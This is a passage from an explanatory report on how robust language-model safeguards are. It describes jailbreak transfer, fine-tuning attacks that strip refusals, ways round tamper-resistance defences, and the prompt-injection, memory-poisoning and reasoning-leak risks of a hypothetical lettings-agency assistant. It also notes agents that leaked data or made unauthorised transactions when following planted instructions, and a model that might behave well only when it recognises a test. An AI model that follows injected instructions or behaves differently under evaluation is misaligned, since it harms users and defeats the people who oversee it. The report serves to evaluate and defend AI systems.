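$$\epsilon\,\|g\|\cos\alpha.$$

If the two models' gradients point the same way, the cosine of the angle between them, $\cos\alpha$, is 1 and the attacker does as well as someone who has the target's weights. If $\cos\alpha$ is 0.3, the attacker needs a change roughly three times as large. If the gradients are at right angles, the attack has almost no effect. Two random directions in a picture of 150,528 numbers are nearly always close to right angles, with a typical $|\cos\alpha|$ of about 0.003, so transfer depends on the two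 models having learned to rely on similar features of their data.

Similar training data, a similar design and a common ancestor make this agreement more likely. Attackers can also look for an input that fools several substitutes at once, since it probably exploits something many models share. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) notes that people often develop jailbreaks on open models and then use them on closed ones. A bank that builds its assistant on a downloadable model is especially exposed, because a fraudster can practise on the same model. Stolen weights are a perfect substitute for the hosted model until the developer retrains it.

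The substitute model lacks the real system's filters and account rules, so an attack that works on it may still fail against the full system. If the attack does work there, query limits and monitoring are of little use, because the attacker has already done the trial and error in private.

### Why further training removes refusals

A language model gets most of its knowledge from initial training, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The developer then fine-tunes it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, some of which teach it to refuse harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves those abilities in place.

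Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model. Each training step adjusts the weights to make the answers in the new examples more likely. If those examples comply with harmful requests, the model learns to stop refusing. This takes far less training than teaching it the subject would, because it already has the knowledge. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers could undo existing protections within several hundred steps or fewer.

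Harmless training can have the same effect. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned protected models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, Circuit Breakers, the jailbreak defence mentioned earlier, quickly stopped working. A firm that adapts a downloaded model to its own documents may therefore weaken the safeguards without meaning to. (Some developers let customers fine-tune hosted models, which gives them a restricted form of the same permission.)

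### Training meant to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. The best-known method is TAR, introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024). During training, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model for 64 steps. TAR then adjusts the original weights so that this attack would have been less effective, and repeats the process 750 times. It also penalises the loss of ordinary abilities.

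Tamirisa and colleagues used a multiple-choice biosecurity exam, on which guessing scores 25%, to test a model protected against fine-tuning attacks. The original model scored 70.5% and the protected one 28.1%. Across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, which used 500 steps by default, the protected model averaged 35.2%. The protection also lowered scores on general knowledge by 10.6 percentage points on average across three versions of the experiment.

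Another method, RepNoise, pushes a model's internal response to harmful requests towards random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after an attacker trained it on up to 10,000 examples.

Qi and colleagues re-tested both methods in 2024. In one experiment they used the published models, code and settings, and changed only the order of the attacker's training examples, which they shuffled at random. They ran each attack five times.

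- TAR's developers had reported that two of the three repeated attacks failed completely and that the other reached about 45% on the biosecurity exam. Qi and colleagues, using 1,000 steps, got above 60% with all three in their best runs.
- Against RepNoise, they tried three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. At two of them, the most harmful of the five runs was almost as harmful as a model with no protection.

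The original figures lay within the range that Qi and colleagues found, so they were not mistakes. But an attacker can run the same attack five times and keep the best result. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, had already reported this variation in an appendix. With one random seed, the protection lasted for three passes through the attacker's data, but with another it failed after one.

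An early version of TAR had a weakness that could be exploited without further training the model. Its score on the biosecurity exam rose from about 25% to above 45% when Qi and colleagues formatted the questions as a chat. TAR's developers released a corrected version, but it often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. It also scored 4.8% on a standard set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model.

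Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, comparable to the ratings for household safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The version of the TAR paper they examined claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, and the current version claims resistance to hundreds.

Even a narrow claim is of limited use if attackers can easily exceed it. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen defences and found that each one relies on a limited model of the attacker. Several of them try to keep a quantity like this one low:

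$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(w+\delta).$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's weights, $\delta$ for a change to them or to the model's internal signals, $L$ for a loss that is low when the model is both safe and useful, and $\Delta$ for the set of changes that the defender has prepared for. The expression resembles the worst-case loss for altered photographs. An attacker who alters a photograph may have a reason to keep the change small, but someone who has downloaded the weights has no such reason and can keep training until the change lies outside $\Delta$.

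Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defences on four models with about seven or eight billion parameters each. They trained the models with three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, at three learning rates. All 72 defended runs produced a model more harmful than the one the developer would have released, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one model at the highest learning rate, harmfulness under all six defences was within 0.013 of the undefended model's. The defences had some partial successes. One kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks damaged the model's general abilities, leaving the attacker with a less useful model.

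These experiments all assume that the attacker fine-tunes the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) raised success rates against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96% without any training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also criticizes the focus on fine-tuning, since people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal signals much more easily than they can retrain it. A developer who claims that a safeguard is "tamper-resistant" should therefore list the kinds of tampering it was tested against.

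### Keeping knowledge out of the model

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning dangerous material by using automatic filters to remove documents related to biological threats from the training data. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The stronger filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. The models showed no loss of ability in other subjects.

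The researchers then fine-tuned these models on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of scientific text about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training much better than models with other protections. The attacker had to teach the subject from scratch, since there was no hidden knowledge to recover.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when supplied with it. When O'Brien and colleagues placed a relevant scientific abstract before a question, the models answered well. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right text may not need much help from a model.

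The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would probably cost about a hundred dollars to rent. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about attackers with small budgets but little about a group that can spend a million dollars. Filtering is also likely to be harder for hacking than for biological weapons, because a model that repairs software well needs much of the knowledge an attacker would want.

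### Harmful fine-tuning as a test

A developer who expects attackers to remove a model's refusals can remove them first and measure how dangerous the model becomes. OpenAI did this before it published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise, data on the harmful subject and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss but not build a similar model from scratch.

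Further training reduced gpt-oss's refusals to nearly 0% while keeping its general abilities. OpenAI then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. In the company's own biology tests, the biology version did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3 on every test but one, where it was a point ahead. The two did about equally well in tests run with an outside organisation. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk, and the results contributed to its decision to publish gpt-oss.

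This is much better evidence than a refusal rate for the original model, because attackers don't have to use that model. It is only a lower bound on what attackers could achieve, despite "worst-case" in the title. OpenAI had also reduced some of the biology material in the training data by about half, but found no clear effect on the model's biology scores, so mild filtering may achieve little.

Few developers seem to publish such tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence in public documents that developers of open-weight models were thoroughly assessing the risks that remain after someone removes the safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies reports much less progress on safeguards for models whose weights attackers can change than for closed models.

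### Safe models used together

A model that is safe by itself may also be dangerous in combination with another. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who have access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that complies but often lacks the skill. Many harmful tasks contain a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. The attacker can give the difficult part to the strong model and the easy part to the weak one, without jailbreaking either.

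One of their experiments had 300 tasks, each of which was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strong model, never succeeded alone. The table shows how five downloadable models did alone (using the better of two methods) and together with Opus.

| Downloadable model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% |
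| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

Every weak model did better with help, though the gain varied widely. The exact success rates matter less than the large differences, because a language model, GPT-4, graded the programs and the tasks were artificial.

Let $s(M)$ be the success rate of an attacker who makes the best use of a set of models $M$. Adding a model to the set can't lower $s(M)$, because the attacker can ignore the new one. But $s(M)$ can be far higher than the rate for any single model in the set, as it was for a set that included Llama 2 70B, so testing each model separately can't rule out a high success rate for the set.

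The effect on a robustness claim depends on what the claim covers. In this experiment, it was true that Opus does not write programs with deliberate security flaws, since it nearly always refused direct requests for them, but false that nobody can use Opus to help make such programs. The second, broader claim depends on which other models exist, so somebody else's release can make it false. Jones and colleagues advise developers to keep testing combinations of models for as long as a model is in use.

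### When an equal model is freely available

Some developers and policymakers argue that a safeguard matters less once people can download an equally capable model. Wallace and colleagues used a related argument for gpt-oss. Because OpenAI could not intervene after publication, they gave extra weight to how much the model would add to the harm that existing models already made possible, and they concluded that it would add little. The argument about safeguards has five premises:

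1. A downloadable model is at least as good as the protected one at the harmful task.
2. Attackers can get past the downloadable model's own safeguards.
3. People who would misuse the protected model can find the other one and afford to run it.
4. Attackers gain nothing by using the two models together.
5. A safeguard is worth only the misuse that it prevents.

If all five are true, the protected model's safeguards are worth very little. How many are true depends on the models and the kind of attack.

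Open-weight models now trail closed models in ability by a matter of months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap of about four months on another general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer gap for hacking ability, at six to seven months. These figures leave out models that companies keep private, and equal scores on a general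 index don't guarantee equal ability at a particular harmful task.

The tampering experiments strongly support the premise that safeguards on the downloadable model are weak. The main exception is a model that never learned the dangerous material.

Blocked users can switch to an open-weight model, but this is harder for some than for others. A large model needs expensive hardware, although people can rent it. An experienced criminal may switch within an hour, while an impulsive teenager may give up when the chatbot on their phone refuses. If nine out of ten blocked users switch, the safeguard still stops one in ten.

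One premise is that an attacker gains nothing by combining the downloadable model with the protected one. The results of Jones and colleagues contradict this premise when the downloadable model is weaker at some part of the task. If it is equally good at every part, the protected model adds nothing. A downloadable model with a slightly lower overall score may still be much weaker at the one part that matters.

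A comparable downloadable model can make safeguards against misuse less useful, but safeguards also protect users from outsiders. A fraudster who wants a bank's assistant to reveal a customer's balance can't get that balance from a private copy of an equally good model. Defences against prompt injection therefore still matter, and may matter more, because the fraudster can practise on the downloadable model.

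Small increases in danger can add up when developers repeatedly argue that a release adds little to what is already available. Suppose each of ten developers in turn releases a model that is 3% more dangerous than the best one already available. Each can truthfully say that it has added little, but the last model is about 34% more dangerous than the one they started from. A developer also can't use the argument to justify being first, since no equal model is available yet.

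A safeguard that will soon lose its value may still be worth having. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to trusted defenders of important software. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. About four months later, GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone, but the defenders had already had time to start repairs.

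### The EU's security exemption

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, contains a version of this argument. Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, sets out the rule under Commitment 6. Developers promise to protect their models against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release until they publish the weights or securely delete them. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download.

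The exemption is narrower than the general argument. It applies only when the protected model is inferior to one already available, not when the two are equal. It also removes only the duty to guard against theft and similar breaches, so the separate duty to make safety measures robust against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks remains. The exemption makes sense for a thief who just wants a capable model to misuse, because stealing a model is hard and the thief could download a better one.

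The rule is less clear about how to compare two models, because the sentence that creates the exemption doesn't say whether a model must be inferior in every dangerous subject or only overall. By Raschka's dates, Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook it on the general index 148 days later. If regulators used that index alone, Fable 5 would have become exempt in early November. But the gap in hacking ability was six to seven months, so Fable 5 might still have been ahead of every downloadable model in that subject. Comparing models subject by subject would fit the purpose of the rule better.

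The exemption also does not account for thieves who want to attack the developer's customers. Thousands of companies may run their assistants on an inferior model, and a stolen copy lets a thief prepare jailbreaks and prompt injections for those assistants without anyone noticing. A better model from another company would be less useful for preparing these attacks. A developer that uses the exemption to spend less on security therefore has weaker grounds for any claim about its hosted system that assumes the weights are secret.

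## What changes when the same model is deployed differently?

Releasing the weights is the most drastic way to give attackers more access, but a company can also do it by adding a feature. For example, a lettings agency might have an assistant on its website for people looking for a flat. The assistant runs on a large developer's hosted model, and its standing instructions include the lowest rent each landlord will accept, which applicants must not find out. An applicant can type up to 2,000 words per conversation and sees only the replies, and the assistant keeps no memory of the conversation afterwards. Under these conditions, testers extract a landlord's minimum rent in 4 of 2,000 attempts, or 0.2%. The agency claims that no method open to an applicant succeeds more than 1% of the time.

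Over the next year the assistant changes five times. If a change only lets attackers see or do more, and the model stays the same, the attacks that worked before still work, so the 0.2% remains a lower bound on the worst case. The testers' failed attempts become much weaker evidence of robustness, since an attack that failed under the old conditions may succeed under the new ones.

### Output scores and fine-tuning

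The agency first sells the assistant to other agencies. Their software connects to it directly and receives each reply along with the model's scores for the most likely next words. The old tests assumed an attacker who sees only text. An employee of another agency can now see whether rewording a prompt makes the secret figure more likely, even if the assistant still refuses to give it.

Scores can also reveal parts of the model itself. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. A language model computes its scores in a final step,

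$$z = W g.$$

Here $g$ is a list of $h$ internal numbers, $W$ is a fixed table of weights, and $z$ is the list of scores, one for each of perhaps 100,000 words or pieces of words. Each list of scores depends on only $h$ numbers, so at most $h$ of the lists are independent, however many somebody collects. Someone with enough lists can therefore work out $h$, the model's width, which many developers keep secret, and also $W$, up to a change of coordinates. The recovered widths were 1,024 and 2,048. For a larger model, gpt-3.5-turbo, the researchers estimated that recovering the last layer would cost under $2,000.

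The attack relied on two features that looked harmless. Customers could see the scores of the top few words, and they could raise or lower the score of any word. Together, these features made the attack about ten times cheaper. OpenAI had given permission for the experiment. After the researchers reported their findings, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

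*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes the same leak but concludes that developers don't need to change their practice, because knowing a model's width doesn't let a competitor rebuild it. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues also saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer. The larger risk for the lettings agency is probably that an attacker can use the scores to guide a search, as in the image experiments described earlier.

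The agency also offers fine-tuning so other agencies can adapt the assistant to their own style. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) explains how such services usually work. The customer uploads pairs of inputs and desired outputs, and a filter checks them for harmful content. If the filter flags too much, the provider rejects the upload. Otherwise, the provider trains a separate copy of the model for that customer. The customer never receives the weights but has some influence over them.

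That influence can be enough to remove refusals. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports near-maximum harmfulness scores for models from several major developers after training through filtered services of this kind. It calls these models' refusal safeguards "illusory". *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work in which 340 hostile examples removed GPT-4's safeguards.

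*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that needs only ten harmless question-and-answer pairs and greatly reduced refusals in two small models. A filter is unlikely to stop such an upload, because the examples contain nothing harmful. According to the paper, models with stronger safeguards may keep more of their refusals, so the attack may work less well on large commercial models.

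Any customer of the fine-tuning service could now be an attacker, and so could anyone whose writing ends up in a customer's training file. An honest agency may also weaken its own copy by accident, as with downloaded models. The agency's tests still apply to the shared model, but each customised copy needs its own tests. One round of testing may not be enough, since *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that safety results for fine-tuned models are inconsistent.

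### Longer documents and longer reasoning

Next, the agency raises the limit from 2,000 to 100,000 words so that applicants can upload whole tenancy agreements. Some attacks get stronger as they fill more of a model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, counts prompt length among the attacker's resources, along with the number of attempts. Tests with short messages don't establish what a message fifty times as long might do. There may also be a new attacker, because an applicant can upload an agreement in which somebody else has hidden instructions.

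Long documents are harder to analyse, so the agency also lets the model reason for longer, which means it writes out more intermediate steps before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues found that this can make a model harder to attack. They tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, mainly on tasks with clear rules. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker could write almost anything. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained hostile instructions. In many of these tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although nobody had trained them against the attacks.

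Requests for forbidden content were an exception. Attackers often found wording that the rules didn't clearly prohibit, and extra reasoning doesn't resolve that ambiguity.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) reply in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that the benefit of longer reasoning depends on attackers not seeing the reasoning. They tested 12 open-weight models with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The table shows how the share of attacks a model resisted changed as its limit rose, judged first by the final answer alone and then by the reasoning alone.

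| Attack | Judged by the answer | Judged by the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | QwQ-32B rose from about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% to below 20% |
| Extracting a secret from the model's instructions | QwQ-32B rose from about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B fell by roughly 60% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B stayed near 70% | Models fell by 20% to 40% |

Wu and colleagues explain the right-hand column with the formula for repeated attempts, treating each token of reasoning as another attempt. If every token has at least a one-in-10,000 chance of containing something the attacker wants, the chance of a leak is at least about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In real reasoning, the risk will vary from token to token, and a model that has dismissed a hostile instruction may never mention it again, but adding more text can't reduce the number of leaks already there.

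In the right-hand column, a response fails if hostile or secret material appears in the reasoning, even if the model then answers correctly. Wu and colleagues accept that this matters little for prompt injection, where the attacker usually wants to change the model's final action. It matters much more for secrets. The lettings assistant might reason that the landlord will accept £900 but that it mustn't reveal this, and then decline to answer, but an applicant who can read the reasoning would still learn the figure.

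Hiding a model's reasoning helps but doesn't remove every problem. Wu and colleagues describe a public contest in which people got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A model that can use tools while it reasons may also act on a hostile instruction before it writes an answer. In a test with simulated tools, one model's resistance to such attacks fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The tested models had no built-in tools, so the result is only a rough guide to commercial agents. A developer who relies on longer reasoning as a defence should list who can read that reasoning and what the model can do before it answers.

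### When the user is honest and the web page is hostile

In the third change, the agency's staff start using the assistant as an agent that reads applicants' emails, looks up properties on the web and sends replies.

If an applicant tries to jailbreak the assistant, the agency can limit that person's messages, ask for identification or close the account. When a hostile email arrives, the user is an honest staff member who wants a summary. The sender needs no account, and closing the staff member's account would punish the victim. The old tests still help predict what a hostile applicant could do through the chat window, but they don't cover an outsider who writes to the agency.

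The number of possible attackers also becomes much larger. Anthropic points out that any web page, embedded document or advertisement may carry instructions to a browser agent, which can click buttons, fill in forms and download files. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration involving Slack AI, the assistant in a workplace messaging service, in which an attacker extracted confidential data from private channels by putting instructions in a public one.

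Developers' own figures show that results depend on the route of attack. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and more often on attacks that came through tools and outside content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for a later model, and the news site The Decoder reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5. The last two rows of the table come from VentureBeat.

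| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | User tries to override the developer's instructions | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Instructions hidden in outside material | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's attacks, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
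| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface with safeguards, up to 200 attempts | 57.1% |

Hidden instructions succeeded against Astra about 21 times as often as direct attacks, though both rates are low. Gray Swan's figure is much higher, partly because it allows 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a rate of 0.21% would rise to only about 3% after 15, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably also stronger than OpenAI's. The two Gray Swan results may not use the same set of attacks, so they are a poor basis for ranking the two developers. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a good result, but a true rate of 2% in similar scenarios would produce it about 7% of the time.

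The two results for Opus 4.6 are the strongest reason to test each deployment separately. An agency that read only the coding result might conclude that the model was immune to prompt injection, then let it control a mouse and a browser without testing it in that setting.

The hostile author may be another agent. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task in a simulated environment and planted a message board that encouraged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of trials and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke such behaviour, so the 52% figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

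### Memory

Staff get tired of repeating their preferences, so the agency gives the assistant a lasting memory. Previously, each conversation started afresh, so if a hostile email misled the assistant, the damage usually ended with that conversation. With memory, the assistant may store a false note, such as a fraudster's account number, and use it every time somebody asks where to send a deposit.

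When an assistant keeps memory between conversations, an attacker no longer has to be present when the harm occurs. Anyone whose text the assistant has read may influence it today, including the author of an email that staff deleted months ago. The earlier tests still apply to an assistant with an empty memory, but new tests have to run over several conversations, with the attack in one and the harm in a later one.

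The model's weights stay the same throughout. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, note that stored records and skills can shape a robot's later behaviour without any change to its parameters. A check that the weights match the tested version would therefore miss a corrupted memory. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, another survey, report that even without an attacker, errors in a system's memory can spread into later decisions and persist through updates. Both surveys mostly concern machines that act in the physical world, and they are better evidence that faulty memory can affect behaviour than of how often it does so in office assistants.

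### Updates that nobody announces

The fifth change is that the developer of the hosted model replaces it with a newer version under the same name, without the agency's knowledge. There may be no new attackers, but people who failed before may now succeed. The old results are still true of the old version, but the agency can no longer assume that any of them apply to the new one.

An update may well improve security. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave its browser agent a new model and stronger safeguards after finding a new class of attacks. OpenAI announced that update, but Rando and colleagues observe that many hosted models change without notice, often in response to newly published attacks.

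Such changes make experiments hard to repeat. Suppose a researcher reports in March that an attack succeeds 30% of the time, and another gets 5% in June. The developer may have made the model more robust, added a filter or blocked only the published wording. One of the researchers may also have made a mistake. Nobody outside the company can retest the March version to find out. Even OpenAI warns that its own scores for older models may come from later versions and differ from the scores it published at launch.

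The agency could repeat a small test every week, but it might still miss a change. If an update raises the true attack success rate from 1% to 3%, a test of 100 independent attempts will still show at most one success about 19% of the time. Output scores gave attackers extra information, but customers can also use them as a signature of the model to detect some kinds of update, as *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* explains.

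Developers can also change the system without changing the model. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that it largely resolved some child-safety problems by rewriting the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service. A company that connects to the model directly and writes its own prompt doesn't get that fix. Anthropic later found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than when accessed directly without a system prompt, and its tests of Mythos 5.1 also showed a benefit from the claude.ai prompt.

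In some deployments, a different model answers certain requests. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 can pass flagged requests on subjects such as hacking or biology to the less capable Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. A tester who records only "Fable 5" may therefore be combining results from two models.

### Models that learn during use

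All these tests assume that the weights stay fixed between updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if they didn't. Normally, the public uses the same model that a testing institute tested and reported on. If the model keeps learning from its users, the public soon has a different one. In the article's example, a coding assistant refuses some requests, and users often object that they are security professionals, as many of them are. A model that learns from their satisfaction may gradually refuse less, even if nobody set out to attack it.

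When user feedback changes a model's shared weights, anyone who gives feedback becomes a possible attacker, even if they never interact with the eventual victim. Repeated testing isn't a complete remedy, because the model may learn from the tests and behave well only when it recognises one. An agency can delete a false note from the model's memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from its weights.

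The article suggests requiring a new test once a model has changed by a certain amount since it was tested. That change is hard to measure because a small amount of learning may alter behaviour a lot. In the fine-tuning experiment, ten harmless examples were enough to weaken refusals. According to the article, large-scale learning during use had not yet reached the most advanced models as of January 2026.

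The table sets out the changes to the lettings assistant, with learning during use added.

| Change | Assumption that fails | New possible attackers | Old results that still apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores | Attackers see only text | People with direct access to the interface | Successful attacks; failures only for attackers who see text alone |
| Fine-tuning service | Outsiders can't influence the weights | Customers and the authors of their training material | Results for the shared model, but not for customised copies |
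| Longer context | Messages have at most 2,000 words | Authors of uploaded documents | Successful attacks; failures only for short messages |
| Web and email access | The attacker is the user | Anyone who can send an email or publish a page | Results for hostile users of the chat window |
| Lasting memory | Each conversation starts afresh | Anyone whose text the assistant has read before | Results with an empty memory |
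| Silent update | The tested model is the one in use | Mostly the same people, who may now succeed | None reliably, until somebody tests the new version |
| Learning during use | The weights stay fixed | Any user whose feedback changes the model | Results for the tested snapshot only |

### Changes that strengthen a claim

A company can also take permissions away. If the model stays the same and attackers can only do less, the worst-case attack success rate can't rise, so a proof or other upper bound for the old system still holds. Some successful attacks also stop working. OpenAI and Google restricted attackers this way when they changed their interfaces, although the attack on the last layer remained possible in some forms at a higher cost.

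Access rules can also narrow the set of attackers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A claim about misuse of Mythos can leave out the general public, but it then depends on Anthropic's checks on applicants and on nobody stealing an approved organisation's login.

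Requiring approval for important actions is another way to narrow permissions. OpenAI tested its agents on office tasks that had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user first. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. Astra's rate of leaking data hardly changed, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. A written policy works only if the model follows it, and these tests measured the agents' own mistakes more than their resistance to attackers.

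A limit in ordinary software is more dependable. If the lettings agency removes the assistant's ability to send email, a hidden instruction can't make it send one, however persuasive the wording. The assistant can still draft replies for staff to send. If staff read each draft before sending it, the agency could make a stronger claim about data theft by email than any amount of testing would support.

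## How fast do attackers improve?

Even if the lettings agency had changed nothing about its assistant for a year, applicants might still get a landlord's minimum rent from it far more often than the testers did. More people try to attack a system after its release than before, and those who succeed can tell others how. Computing also gets cheaper, and AI systems can help design attacks.

### More people

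Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a public contest that rewarded people for jailbreaking a model into helping with hacking. By 5 June 2026, four days before the models' release, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took roughly 1,000 hours, without finding a universal jailbreak.

If people find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance that $h$ hours of testing find none is

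$$e^{-\lambda h}.$$

If testers find an average of one jailbreak per 10,000 hours, they will find none in 1,000 hours about 90% of the time. At the same rate, 100,000 people who each spend an hour on the released model will find ten on average. Real attackers won't match these numbers exactly, since a curious customer's hour is probably less productive than that of somebody competing for a reward, and several people may find the same jailbreak. But a clean result from 1,000 hours of testing is weak evidence that a model will resist jailbreaks in a product that hundreds of millions of people can use.

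Attackers can also do more once a model is released. The contestants couldn't connect their own software to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a refusal. Customers who connect to a model directly can usually automate their attacks and go back to an earlier point when the model refuses.

Attackers start trying to jailbreak a model as soon as it launches. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, so the episode is stronger evidence of an attempt than of a success.

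### Shared attacks

Once someone has developed an attack, others can use it without repeating the work. Suppose an attack takes an expert seven hours to develop and ten minutes to apply. A hundred people who share it would need about 24 hours in total, including development, or about 14 minutes each. If each had to develop it alone, they would need more than 700 hours in total.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes how one of the institute's expert testers defeated a leading system's safeguards against biological misuse in only ten minutes, because a publicly known attack still worked.

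One study collected over 60,000 successful prompt injections from the public, according to *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Professional testers also accumulate knowledge, and many of the outside testers OpenAI hires carry their techniques over from one model to the next, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

Developers also learn about an attack when it is published, and the developer of a hosted model can then block it for every user at once. An attacker who wants a technique to keep working therefore has a reason to share it with only a few people, so the best attacks in use may not be public.

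### Cheaper computing

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost of attacks falls at the same rate, an attack that takes $10,000 of AI work today will take about $770 in a year and $59 in two.

The cost of the whole attack may fall much more slowly. Suppose the attack also requires $6,000 of an expert's time and $4,000 for accounts and queries to the target. The total falls from $20,000 to about $10,770, a 46% drop, even though the AI work has become 92% cheaper. The target's developer sets the price of the queries and can close the accounts.

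Epoch AI's estimate is also for reaching a fixed test score, and an attack may need an ability the test doesn't measure. A cheap model may not succeed at all, like the weaker Gemini models that never hijacked Gemini 4 Argon in the tests by Kurakin and colleagues. An attacker who always needs the newest model pays its price. But an attack's cost can fall much faster than 13-fold if somebody publishes it.

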